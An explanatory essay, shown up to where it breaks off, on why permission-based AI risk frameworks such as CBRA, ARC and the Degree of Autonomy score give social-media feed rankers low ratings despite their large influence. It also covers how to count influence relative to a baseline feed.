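# Rating recommender systems: large influence with few permissions

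## What a recommender system does and which permissions it holds

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Elaine Rich built the first one, Grundy, in 1979. It asked people questions, sorted them into types and suggested books to suit each type. Shops, streaming services and social networks now run far larger ones. A feed ranker is the recommender system behind a social or video feed. It is a good running example because several platforms have published a fair amount about how theirs work.

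The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, emphasises order in its definition of a recommender system. The definition, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, covers any fully or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest or prioritise information, or to determine the "relative order or prominence of information displayed".

People who assess the risks of AI often rate a system by its permissions, such as which tools it can call, what it can write to, and whether a human approves each step. A feed ranker can score low on such a rating even though it decides what a very large number of people see. Following a single request through the software shows how this is possible.

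### One feed request

When someone opens X, the software first fetches context on that user, such as recent likes and replies and the list of accounts the user follows. It then gathers candidate posts from two places, as X (2026) explains in the notes to its published code. The first is a store of recent posts from accounts the user follows. The second is a component that searches everyone else's posts. It turns the user's history into a string of numbers, does the same for each post, and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from a blocked or muted account. Facebook makes a similar first cut, using a lightweight model to narrow the pool to about 500 posts, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026.

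A model then estimates how likely the user is to react to each candidate in each of several ways. X's model estimates fifteen probabilities, including that the user will like the post, reply to it, click on it, linger over it or report it. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes in up to 1,000 posts from a member's past feed, along with what the member did about each, and predicts likes, comments, shares and "long dwell" (staying on a post beyond a set time).

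The ranker needs one number per post, so it multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

X and LinkedIn both work this way. On X, likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. Platforms change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out after Twitter first released code in 2023.

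The software then sorts the candidates by score and keeps the top ones. X also lowers the scores of repeated authors so that one account does not fill the screen, and Facebook avoids showing several videos in a row. LinkedIn has a few hundred milliseconds to do all of this, and it handles tens of thousands of requests a second.

The platform logs when the user scrolls, taps or leaves, and these logs become training data. LinkedIn updates its ranking models every day on new reactions, so tomorrow's predictions depend partly on what today's ranking showed people.

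Some rankers still gather, score, and sort posts, but without making predictions. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) includes a simple scoring formula with a weight of 0.28 on how recent a post is, 0.25 on whether the user follows its creator, and smaller weights on four other features, such as shared topics and past likes.

### Three posts and one weight

A hypothetical example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. A user has three candidate posts: a friend's photo of a new dog, an argument about parking charges, and a ten-minute video on mending a bicycle. The model predicts clicks, long watches and replies for each post. Clicks and long watches always have a weight of 1, while the weight on replies changes.

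| Post | Click | Reply | Long watch | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Parking argument | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 1.10 |
| Repair video | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

When a reply has a weight of 1, the repair video ranks first and the parking argument last. If someone at the platform changes only that weight, to 10, the argument scores 0.20 + 0.80 + 0.10 = 1.10 and the whole order reverses, even though the posts, the user and the predictions are the same.

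The order reverses in steps as the reply weight rises. The argument passes the dog photo once the weight exceeds 3 and passes the video at about 4.3. The dog photo passes the video at 7.5. Changing the weight between two of these points doesn't change the order. A rater who knows only the weights therefore knows rather little about the ranking, because their effect depends on how close together the scores are.

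The same gap limits what a rater can learn from legally required disclosures. The Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) requires platforms to set out in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems and the reasons for their relative importance. A platform could truthfully write "replies matter more to us than clicks" whether its reply weight was 2 or 10, even though those two weights produce opposite feeds in the toy case.

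Negative weights can move a post just as far. Suppose the model also gives a 1% chance that the user will report the parking argument and no chance that they will report the other two posts, and a report has a weight of −50. The argument's score falls by 0.50 to 0.60, which moves it from first place to last without anyone removing it or checking it against a rule.

The order of a feed matters only if people respond to it, and they seem to. *Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky, found that a post's position strongly affected how often users liked or reposted it. Some of that could be due to good ranking, since a ranker that works will put the posts people like near the top. But Meta's engineers appear to think position matters in itself, because they use a post's place in the feed as one of the signals for predicting whether a user will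 scroll past it.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) simulates X with a ranker that gives each post exposures in proportion to its score divided by the median score, up to a limit of 50,000. This proportionality is a modelling assumption. In a real feed, a post's position depends on how its score compares with those of the other candidate posts, so a small lead can add many exposures and widening it can add none.

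### What the ranker can read and write

A permission is a formal right to act on other systems, for instance to write to a database, send a message or spend money. An actuator is any channel through which a system changes the world without a person acting in between, such as a robot arm or a payment interface that software can use on its own.

Feed rankers read a lot of data about each user. X's ranker fetches the user's engagement history, followed topics, IP address, network of mutual follows and record of posts already served. Facebook's signals include the number of seconds a user spent on status updates over the past 14 days and how much the user has searched for a particular friend. LinkedIn's model uses a numerical summary of each member's profile, which LinkedIn refreshes daily.

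Recommender systems write very little data. X's server returns a list of ranked posts for one user, then caches and logs the request. Its filters remove posts from that response but not from the platform. None of the ranking stages in X's description publishes a post, sends a message or changes anyone's account. Retraining makes a lasting change, but to the ranker's own model. As long as people rather than an AI make the posts, the ranker's only routine output is the order in which posts appear on a screen.

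A feed ranker has permissions similar to those of a read-only tool, such as the search box on a company's document store, but its audience is closer to that of a mass medium. LinkedIn's feed ranker serves a network of 1.2 billion members. That figure is an exposure indicator, a measure of how far a system's outputs reach people and decisions. It is a crude one, because activity on LinkedIn is very uneven and many members presumably see little of the feed. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish a better indicator, their average monthly active users in the EU, at least every six months.

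When LinkedIn tested its new ranker against the old one on live traffic, time spent rose by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%, Hertel and colleagues report. They describe no new permissions for the software. A permission-based rating, which is a risk rating driven mainly by a system's permissions, its tools and its freedom from human approval, would therefore have stayed the same. This shows that an upgrade can change users' behaviour without changing the system's permissions. The increases are small, and the test compared one engagement-seeking ranker with another, so they don't measure ranking's total effect.

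A person also chose to give each of those extra likes. That person is a human intermediary, someone whose choice comes between the system's output and the final effect. Deciding whether that choice should lower the system's rating is harder than it looks.

### Is ranking itself an action?

One objection to describing a feed ranker as a system with "no actuators" is that ranking is itself an action that affects people. The objection is strongest from the perspective of the person who wrote the post. A reader who sees an argument about parking still chooses whether to reply, but if the software ranks that post last, its author immediately loses an audience without anyone else having to act. If the author wanted reach, the ranker has directly withheld it, which comes close to the definition of an actuator.

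EU law treats some of this as a decision against a person. Maynard explains that when a platform demotes a post, it must give the author a statement of reasons, just as it would for a removal. Users can also appeal. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal channels and that platforms overturned around 30% of them. Those figures combine reduced visibility with removals and suspensions, so the share that concerns ranking is unclear. The European Commission counted about 3.8 billion statements of reasons over six months of 2026, with 43% of the decisions fully automated, but the most common measures were blocking access and removal.

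Demoting a post differs little from scoring it low. Meta predicts whether a post is problematic and should get less distribution, and combines that prediction with all the others to produce the final order. The penalty is one more term in the sum, like the −50 in the toy case.

Platforms also connect ranking to systems that clearly do take action. In August 2026, X began testing a tool that shows users any labels on their accounts or posts that might limit visibility, Social Media Today reported. A label on an account penalizes its owner, and the feed applies the penalty. X published much of its ranking and filtering code at the same time, but it withheld the systems that use its language model Grok to predict rule-breaking, according to Kumari in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X said spammers could exploit them. An outside rater therefore can't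 examine the code for the part of the system that comes closest to imposing penalties.

X's code also includes a module that places ads in the feed. Advertisers commonly buy such slots in automated auctions, and the software that settles those auctions spends the advertisers' money, which clearly counts as a permission.

The objection is right about the platform as a whole and, at least for authors, partly right about the ranker. "No actuators" is still the category a ranker falls into on a permission-based rating, which depends on whether a system has a formal right to act on other systems. But the phrase is misleading as a description of the system, and "few permissions" is safer.

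The rating therefore depends heavily on where the rater draws the system's boundary. Meta's description of Facebook Feed covers only posts from friends, Pages and groups that the user has chosen, and leaves suggested content and ads to other systems, although all three appear on the same screen. Within that boundary, the system has almost no permissions. If the rater instead includes the whole feed, along with the ad auction and rule enforcement, the system can spend money and restrict accounts, which even a permission-based rating should reflect. The rater should write down the boundary before scoring anything.

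The rater can't tell from either boundary how much influence the ordering has. To judge that, the rater needs to know how many people the ordering reaches, how strongly it steers them compared with a baseline such as a chronological feed, and how much of the resulting behaviour feeds back into later recommendations. For the parking argument, the rater needs to find out how many people see it at the top of their feeds, how much higher it ranks than it would in chronological order, and how many of its replies are used to train the model to predict more replies.

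## Scoring a feed ranker under existing frameworks

Every score below uses the narrow boundary, which leaves out the ad auction and the enforcement of platform rules. We assume that the ranker retrains daily and serves hundreds of millions of people, and that no employee approves individual feeds.

### Autonomy levels

Much of the recent work on rating AI concerns agents, meaning software that takes its own actions to carry out tasks. One simple way to rate an agent is by how far it can go before a person has to step in. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposes a scale of this kind, with six levels modelled on the standard for self-driving cars. Reavis is chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

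At Level 0 the AI gives information, analysis or recommendations, and people perform every action. Reavis calls the risk at this level "minimal" because the AI cannot act. From Level 1 upwards the AI can act, but a person approves each action at Level 1, a whole plan at Level 2 and a set of limits at Level 3. At Level 4 people only monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong, and at Level 5 the system sets its own goals.

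A feed ranker recommends posts and people decide how to act on them, so it fits most naturally at Level 0. At that level, Reavis mainly suggests checking output quality and checking for information leaks. A ranker could pass both checks and still rank every post about a local election so low that few people see it.

If the rater counts putting posts in order as an action, the ranker acts constantly without approval while staff watch for anomalies. That puts it at Level 4, four levels higher than if ordering posts doesn't count as an action. At Level 4, Reavis wants executives to sign off on the system and staff to have a kill switch.

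Reavis offered the scale as a draft for discussion and added that risk depends on a system's capabilities as well as its autonomy. But Reavis means capabilities like making payments and running code, and adding them to the scale would leave a ranker's rating roughly the same.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues instead sort agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator makes the plans and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only read the agent's activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. Someone scrolling through a feed fits none of these roles well. They decide what to tap, as an operator would, but have little control over the order of items beyond muting accounts or switching feeds. They also get less information than an observer, because they can't see what the ranker left out.

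Feng and colleagues make one useful distinction, between autonomy (how far developers design a system to run without its user) and agency (its capacity to form an intention and carry it out). Their example is an agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but can use only a calculator. It has high autonomy, but low agency because it has so few tools. A feed ranker looks a lot like that agent. Neither term covers how many people rely on the results.

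### CBRA: four scores multiplied together

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) sets out a fuller method, in which the rater multiplies four scores:

risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

The text describes a five-point scale for each factor, but the scoring table has only three points, so totals run from 1 to 81. Each factor has anchors that describe what a low or high score looks like.

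| Factor | Low (1) | High (3) | Feed ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Convenience features and nonessential analysis | Revenue, safety, security or legal duties depend on it | 3 |
| Autonomy | Recommends, with clear human review | Chains tools, launches jobs, adapts across sessions | 1 |
| Permission | Narrow, read-only access to nonsensitive data | Writes to live systems, changes policies, impersonates users | 1 |
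| Impact radius | Isolation and easy rollback contain a failure | Harm spreads fast and is hard to reverse | 3 |

A platform funded by advertising depends on its feed for revenue, so criticality is 3. A bad update could reach every user within hours, so impact is also 3. The ranker only recommends and writes almost nothing, which suggests a 1 for each of the other two factors. The score is 3 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 9 out of 81.

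The scores of 1 for autonomy and permission are both disputable. Nobody reviews the recommendations, and the ranker adapts as it retrains, so autonomy could be 2 or even 3. Browsing histories and IP addresses are sensitive, so permission could arguably be 2. The total is 36 if both factors are 2, and 54 if autonomy is 3 and permission is 2.

A rater who keeps permission at 1 can't get far, though. The other three factors could all be at their maximum and the total would still be 27, a third of the top score. The Alliance's own example of a high-risk system is an agent that can change access rules inside a company's live systems, with scores of 3, 2, 3 and 3. Those multiply to 54. (The paper prints 48, which no four scores between 1 and 3 can produce.)

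The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) explains that because the scores multiply, even a small cut in permissions can greatly reduce the total. Lowering the permission score from 3 to 1 cuts the total by two thirds. This is appropriate for a company buying software, because it gives security teams a good reason to limit the access of an agent that could delete a database. But a feed ranker has very little access to begin with, so its total is low without anyone having made it safer.

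Permissions count a second time in the impact score. The rater has to judge the worst plausible harm in one bad scenario, given the permissions and autonomy the company granted. A rater who takes that condition seriously might decide that a read-only system can't do much damage and score its impact as 1, which lowers the total to 3.

One of the Alliance's four kinds of impact is "influence impact", which concerns whether a system could poison shared knowledge, models or other agents in ways that last. In context, "shared knowledge" seems to mean something like a company's document store, though a rater could stretch it to cover what the public believes.

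CBRA's formula gives the ranker 9 out of 81, but CBRA has no numerical cut-offs between low, medium and high risk, so a rater has to interpret the score by comparing the ranker with written descriptions. Although the score is low, the descriptions suggest that the ranker is high-risk. In one of them, the Cloud Security Alliance suggests that a generative AI system that automatically moderates content on a large social platform might be high-risk, because mistakes at scale could influence public discourse. A ranker handles the same posts for the same audience and can push any of them down to where almost nobody looks, so there seems to be little reason to rate it lower than the moderator.

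### The Degree of Autonomy score

Banks keep inventories of the statistical models they use and grade each one by how much rides on it. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, extended this practice to AI agents with a Degree of Autonomy score:

R = 0.6 × I × A + 0.4 × T

I is impact, from 1 to 10. A is freedom from human oversight, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is the total of the points for each of the agent's tools. A read-only tool adds 0.5 points if it uses internal data and 1 if it calls an outside service. A tool that can write adds 2.5 if its effects are reversible and 5 if they aren't. T can't exceed 20, so R can't exceed 38. An agent with an R of 28.5 or more is in Tier 1, the highest. Tier 2 starts at 15.2, and anything below that is in Tier 3, the lowest.

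The impact scale (I) has anchors at 1 for plain information retrieval that leads to no action, 5 for advice to a human decision-maker with real authority, and 10 for direct write access to a trading or credit system without human confirmation. A feed ranker gives something like advice, so the closest anchor is I = 5. Nobody reviews individual rankings, so A = 5. With no tools, R = 0.6 × 5 × 5 = 15.0, which is 0.2 below the middle tier. If the rater counts the database of user histories as one read-only internal tool, T = 0.5 and R is exactly 15.2, the threshold for that tier.

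| Reading of the feed ranker | I | A | T | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each user's click counts as human approval | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 3 (lowest) |
| It only retrieves information | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3.0 | 3 (lowest) |
| It gives advice and nobody reviews it | 5 | 5 | 0 | 15.0 | 3 (lowest) |
| The same, with one read-only internal tool | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 15.2 | 2 (middle) |
| Its worst possible harm is extreme | 10 | 5 | 0 | 30.0 | 1 (highest) |

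Narayanan and Nagaraj write that a large number of tools can never, by itself, lift an agent's tier, but they prove only that tools can't carry an agent from zero to 15.2, since the tool term adds at most 8 points. An agent that already has 15.0 can reach 15.2 with just the least powerful tool on the list. Real rankers query several data stores, so most raters who choose I = 5 and A = 5 would place a ranker just inside Tier 2, regardless of the size of its audience. The closest score in the example inventory is 15.8, for an agent that values collateral.

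The case for the lowest score, A = 1, is weak because it counts each click as approval. A = 1 means that a person approves each action before it happens, but the ranker has already ordered the posts by the time anyone clicks. The click also endorses only one post, not the order of the rest. It may still make the ranker's influence less direct, but that does not amount to oversight.

Impact is harder to score. Narayanan and Nagaraj define it as the maximum potential financial or operational harm from a wrong or manipulated output. That definition allows a 10 for a ranker that shows a forged video to half the electorate, although "financial or operational" describes the damage awkwardly. The anchors point to a lower score, because they match a 10 with write access and a 5 with advice. A rater who picks the nearest anchor will give the ranker a 5, while one who works from the definition could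 defend a much higher score.

Moving a feed ranker to a higher tier wouldn't necessarily help, either. Before a Tier 1 agent can run, it must pass tests with malicious prompts and boundary tests on its tool calls, and its owners must collect at least 500 samples of its written reasoning. A conventional feed ranker takes no prompts and writes no reasoning, so promoting it to Tier 1 would mostly add tests that don't apply to it. Tier 3, the lowest tier, requires only checks on the distribution of an agent's outputs, which are closer to what a ranker needs.

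### TrustX ARC: one high score decides

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) combines scores very differently. The rater scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, and a single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, Tier 3. In the Degree of Autonomy score, Tier 3 is the lowest tier, so "a Tier 3 feed ranker" means opposite things under the two frameworks.

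These are plausible scores for the ranker:

| Dimension | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | Nobody oversees rankings in real time |
| Decision scope | 1 | Each decision covers one user's feed |
| Temporal coupling | 3 | Users' reactions continuously feed back into the model |
| Action authority | 1 | The output is advisory |
| System reach | 2 | It reads several internal data stores |
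| Blast radius | 3 | It is public-facing |
| Persistence | 3 | It draws on a long-term history of each user |
| Reversibility | 2 | A refresh changes the feed, but people have already seen the posts |
| Control authority | 1 | It supervises no other agents |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | It uses confidential data on behaviour |
| Aggregation risk | 3 | It makes inferences from many sessions |
| Data egress paths | 1 | It returns a list to one user |

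The total is 25, an average of 2.08. Liu and colleagues give the same total to their example of an agent that uses outside tools, and 23 to physical agents such as surgical robots and self-driving cars. Another rater would change some of these numbers, but probably not the tier. Being "public-facing" is enough to determine the tier, and it would be hard to argue that a social media feed isn't.

This rule works well for a system that has few permissions. The ranker gets a 1 for action authority because its output is only advisory, but that 1 can't cancel out a 3 on another property. Liu and colleagues defend the rule for this reason, arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one.

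Too many systems fall into the top tier. A village library whose website suggests three novels to visitors also runs a public-facing recommender system, so its system falls into the same tier as the feed of a platform with a billion members. The library would face the same recommended controls, such as outside validation, reports to regulators and possibly approval by a board.

The rule is strict. Twelve dimensions with three possible scores each allow 531,441 different profiles. Only 4,096 of them, less than 1%, avoid a 3, and only one, with a 1 in every row, counts as low risk. Real systems don't spread evenly across those profiles, but four of the seven example types in the paper still end up in the top tier. ARC can therefore flag a public recommender system as worth attention, but it doesn't help much in deciding which of two such systems deserves more. Comparing their total scores wouldn't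 solve this, because blast radius is capped at 3 whether a system reaches a thousand people or a billion.

The worked examples also suggest that people apply the anchors loosely. Liu and colleagues count customer-facing FAQ bots as knowledge assistants, a type they give a 1 for blast radius. They give commerce agents, which carry out purchases and payments, a 1 for action authority, the score for systems that only read or advise. Both types come out as medium risk. Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a main limitation. If they can give a customer-facing bot a 1, a platform's risk team might well persuade itself to give the feed a 2.

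*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) also assigns a system's tier by the highest of four scores. It lists mass communication at scale as a high-consequence domain, alongside defence and critical infrastructure, and places any system offered for operational use in such a domain in the top tier. A feed ranker would therefore be in the top tier whatever tools it had. But MAIAM is for deciding who may have access to an AI model, so applying it to a platform's own ranker stretches it beyond that purpose.

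Stanford University's *Know Your Risks* labels exposure separately from risk. Its Low tier is for internal, informational systems that only read data and have no contact with outsiders. A second label records whether the output goes to one person, an internal workflow or people outside the university. A read-only system that recommended courses to applicants would presumably fall outside the Low tier, and it would carry the "external-facing" label, which brings content filtering and continuous monitoring. The second label is a good way to stop a low permission score from hiding public exposure. Like ARC's blast radius, though, it doesn't record how many outsiders there are. The rules also cover only the university's own systems.

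### Public ratings and EU law

The frameworks above cover agents or AI models in general. Other bodies have rated recommender systems directly and reached very different conclusions.

In December 2023 the EU's institutions reached a deal on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* listed recommender systems and spam filters as minimal-risk applications that get a "free-pass" from the Act's obligations.

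Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its *Recommendation Systems in Social Media* (2024) rates the overall risk "High". The reviewers gave a high rating on six of their eight principles and a moderate one on the other two, which concern helping people connect and using data responsibly. Permissions are not a factor in the method. *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes a table that combines the likelihood of a harm with its consequences, with a focus on children and teenagers. A harm with "considerable" consequences counts as high risk once it is probable, and there is an "unacceptable" rating above that.

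The reviewers also gave "High" ratings in Common Sense Media's *Recommended Content in TikTok* (2024) and *Recommended Content in Instagram* (2024), so their labels separate large platforms no better than ARC's tiers do. Common Sense Media concedes that studies of social media and well-being conflict, so the likelihood half of the rating must involve a good deal of judgement.

The Austrian Lab for AI Trust (ALAIT), a government-funded research project, scores systems on two five-point scales, one for autonomy and one for the risk of the setting. *News Recommendation Systems*, a 2026 ALAIT dossier that also covers social media, gives these systems a 5 for autonomy and a 3 for setting, and calls the combination "high risk". A 3 for setting describes AI that affects society as a whole but has no significant effect on any particular individual. Of the anchors discussed here, this one comes closest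 to describing a feed ranker's influence.

The autonomy score is less convincing. ALAIT puts news recommenders at Level 5 because they run with little or no human intervention, but the same scale lists recommenders in online shops as an example of Level 2, because the AI offers options and the user chooses. Both reasons apply to both systems, since a shop's recommender also runs with little or no human intervention and a news reader also chooses which headline to tap. The scale should define autonomy either by who makes the final choice, which would support Level 2, or by who supervises the ranking, which would support Level 5.

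The AI Act came close to treating the largest feeds as high-risk. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. According to the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, members added the recommender systems of major social media platforms to the high-risk list. Davis Wright Tremaine's *European Union AI Amendments Approved* (2023) places the entry at point 8(ab) of Annex III, which lists high-risk uses. The entry applied only to platforms the EU had designated as very large under the Digital Services Act and, according to Chambers, only when they recommended user-generated content, so it would not have covered a film-streaming service's suggestions.

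The European Parliament's test for high risk would have suited feeds fairly well. Under its amended text of the AI Act, regulators were to weigh a harm's severity, intensity, probability and duration together. One of Parliament's examples was a high probability of affecting a group of people at low intensity over a long time. Platforms could also have avoided the high-risk label. National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* noted that certain providers could rebut the presumption that their system was high-risk. A provider would send the national authority a reasoned notice, perhaps a page long, and the authority would have three months to object.

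The entry was dropped in negotiations with national governments, and the Commission's "free-pass" came six months after the vote. Even if the entry had stayed, its duties wouldn't apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that under a later deal, the obligations on stand-alone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027. The same deal gives the EU's AI Office oversight of certain AI systems embedded in very large platforms, according to Slaughter and May's *EU agree simplification of AI rules*. This doesn't change those systems' risk category.

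The EU regulates feeds separately under the Digital Services Act. Very large platforms must explain their main ranking parameters, offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and give vetted researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. The European Commission wrote that recommender systems are "minimal risk" under the AI Act because they pose little or no risk to citizens' rights or safety. That is difficult to reconcile with the Digital Services Act, which treats the largest feeds as a possible source of systemic risk. The two laws would fit together better if the label meant only that recommender systems have no duties under the AI Act because another law already covers them, but the Commission didn't give that reason.

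### Where the low scores come from

None of these frameworks was written for social media. Reavis was writing about enterprise agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance mainly about software that companies buy. Narayanan and Nagaraj wrote for banks, and Liu and colleagues for organisations that build their own agents. A low score for a feed ranker is therefore not evidence that the frameworks work badly for their intended uses.

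But a social media company is also an enterprise, and its risk team could easily use CBRA to review its own ranker. The team would then mainly be scoring the ranker's risks to the company. A feed that made money and broke no laws could score well while doing a lot of harm to its readers.

CBRA is the only framework in which the formula itself causes the low rating, because a permission score of 1 lowers the highest possible total by two thirds. Under ARC's rule, the same four scores would put the ranker in the top tier instead of giving it 9 out of 81. The formula for the Degree of Autonomy score has a much smaller effect. An agent with no tools loses at most 8 of the 38 points, and a ranker with I = 10 and A = 5 reaches the top tier without tools.

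Anchors are a more common problem. Reavis ties minimal risk to the inability to act, Narayanan and Nagaraj illustrate the highest impact with write access, and CBRA makes impact conditional on permissions. These anchors all describe harm by access, so a system with a lot of influence and little access has no obvious place on the scale. Anchors based on the number of people affected would fix much of this.

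The scores change most with how the rater interprets the frameworks' terms. Treating a click as approval divides the Degree of Autonomy score by five, and treating ranking as an action moves the same software from Level 0 to Level 4 on Reavis's scale. Both choices depend on whether the ranking or the user's response to it needs oversight. More precise calculation can't settle that question, and two careful raters who answer it differently will produce scores that aren't comparable.

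## Deciding how to count influence that passes through people

Before measuring anything, a rater has to decide how much of what people do after seeing a feed should count as the ranker's influence. Agency is different from influence, so the rater can't settle this by relying on research on AI agents, which treats a system as less of an agent when its effects pass through people.

### Why agency is not influence

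*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that tend to give a system more agency. One is directness of impact, the degree to which the system's actions affect the world "without mediation or intervention by a human". The others are underspecification (the system can reach a goal without detailed instructions), goal-directedness (it acts as if it were pursuing a measurable objective) and long-term planning.

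A feed ranker is strongly goal-directed, and some recommenders also plan ahead. Chan and colleagues report that Meta, YouTube and Spotify have deployed recommenders that use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward and can aim at long-run results. But a ranker scores low on directness, at least where readers are concerned, because nearly all its effects pass through people.

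*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of 67 agents, uses the same four characteristics. It points out that chatbots often cause harm when a user acts on the output, for instance by running malicious code the chatbot wrote, whereas an agent can cause harm directly, for instance by hacking a website. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) repeats the contrast but tests for agency and impact separately. The agency test requires write access to a computer, among other things, while the impact test requires only one of three features, such as a developer worth at least $1 billion. Facebook's feed ranker would easily pass the impact test but fail the agency test.

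Directness describes the route an effect takes, while influence is the size of the resulting change. A motion sensor that switches on an office light acts directly but changes very little. A ranker that led one voter in a thousand to stay home would act only through voters, but it could decide a close election. Chan and colleagues would presumably agree, since they warn that many low-stakes decisions can add up to lasting harm. They cite a rent-setting algorithm that may have helped push up rents across the United States.

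### Three ways to count

Suppose the argument about parking charges from the earlier example links to a petition. The ranker shows the post to 1,000,000 people and 20,000 of them sign. Of those, 18,000 would have signed even with a chronological feed, perhaps because they follow the author or a friend would have sent them the link.

A rater could count nothing past a free human choice. Signing is a free choice, so the ranker's influence is 0. A rater could instead count everything downstream of the ranking, which gives 20,000. Or the rater could count only the difference from a baseline feed, which gives 2,000. As a formula, the difference rule is:

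effect = average of [Y(ranker) − Y(baseline)]

Y(ranker) is 1 if a person would sign when shown the ranked feed and 0 if they wouldn't, and Y(baseline) is the same for the baseline feed. The average difference is (20,000 − 18,000) ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.002, or two extra signatures per thousand people. Nobody can observe both values for the same person, so researchers compare the averages of two similar groups.

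People already disagree in roughly this way about what "amplification" means. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, found three common meanings: that a post got more reach than it would have under another design, that the platform simply showed it, or that the user didn't ask for it or had no control over seeing it. The third is somewhat like stopping the count at a free choice.

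If we stop counting influence at a free choice, a village library's book suggestions and the feed of a platform with a billion members both score 0, so the score doesn't help a rater decide which one deserves attention. The rater would also have to decide which choices are free, which is difficult. One proposed American law exempted results that a user "specifically searches for". Stray and colleagues ask about someone who searches for "politics" and gets conspiracy theories about politicians. It isn't clear that this person chose those results.

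Counting everything credits the ranker with a lot of behaviour that would have happened anyway, though it is easy to do because the platform's logs already contain the number. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) examined nine months of Amazon browsing by 2.1 million people and found that about 30% of product page views came from clicks on recommendations. But a person looking at winter gloves who clicks on a recommended hat might well have searched for a hat without the recommendation.

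To separate the two, the researchers looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped while direct visits to the product recommended beside them stayed flat. (A novelist's television appearance wouldn't qualify if it raised demand for all of their books.) If interest in the recommended product hasn't changed, any extra clicks on it should be due to the recommendation. Using more than 4,000 such products, Sharma and colleagues estimated that at least 75% of the recommendation clicks they studied would probably have happened anyway. They also cite an experiment in which a Latin American shopping site randomly turned recommendations on or off for 600,000 users. Recommendations raised page views per user by 5–9%, far less than one would expect from a 30% share of clicks.

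These are shopping sites, where people often arrive with something in mind. People who open a social feed usually don't, so the share of activity that would have happened without recommendations may well be lower. That share is still unlikely to be zero, so counting all activity as the recommender's influence probably overstates it.

The difference rule is the best of the three for measuring influence, but it has two problems. The first is that it gives a net figure. Suppose another 500 people would have signed with the chronological feed but don't sign with the ranked one, because the ranker put the post too far down their feeds. The baseline total is then 18,500 and the effect falls to 1,500, although the ranker changed what 2,500 people did. An experiment that compares totals can measure only the net 1,500.

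The choice of which people to average over can also distort the result. The ranking selected the 1,000,000 people who saw the post, so that group leaves out anyone who would have seen it only in chronological order. It's safer to average over a group that the ranker couldn't have selected, such as everyone who had an account the day before.

### Choosing the baseline

The answer of 2,000 depends on comparing the ranker with a chronological feed. Other baselines could give very different answers, as these invented figures show:

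| Baseline feed | Signatures with the baseline | Effect of the ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's version of the ranker | 19,700 | 300 |
| Newest posts first | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Random posts from followed accounts | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| Most-liked posts first | 23,000 | −3,000 |

The ranker and its 20,000 signatures are the same in every row. Counting all of the signatures is equivalent to adding a row in which nobody signs, a result no realistic feed would produce.

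Researchers most often use a chronological baseline. It suits Twitter (now X), which kept 1% of its users on a chronological timeline when it introduced ranking in 2016 and so had real people to compare with. But newest-first ordering isn't neutral. Stray and colleagues note that it rewards accounts that post often and has no defence against spam. A chronological baseline also makes little sense on many other services. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) considers it plausible for Twitter but finds no similarly natural baseline for YouTube, Netflix, Spotify or Amazon.

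A chronological feed also depends on whom people follow, which the ranker may have shaped. *The Myth of the Algorithm* (Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) demonstrates the problem with a simulation of 100 accounts whose interests are drawn from the same distribution. The ranker gives some arbitrarily chosen accounts a boost unrelated to relevance, and users have a 5% chance of following each account they see. After 50 rounds, the paper compares how often the favoured accounts appear in the ranked feed and in a chronological one.

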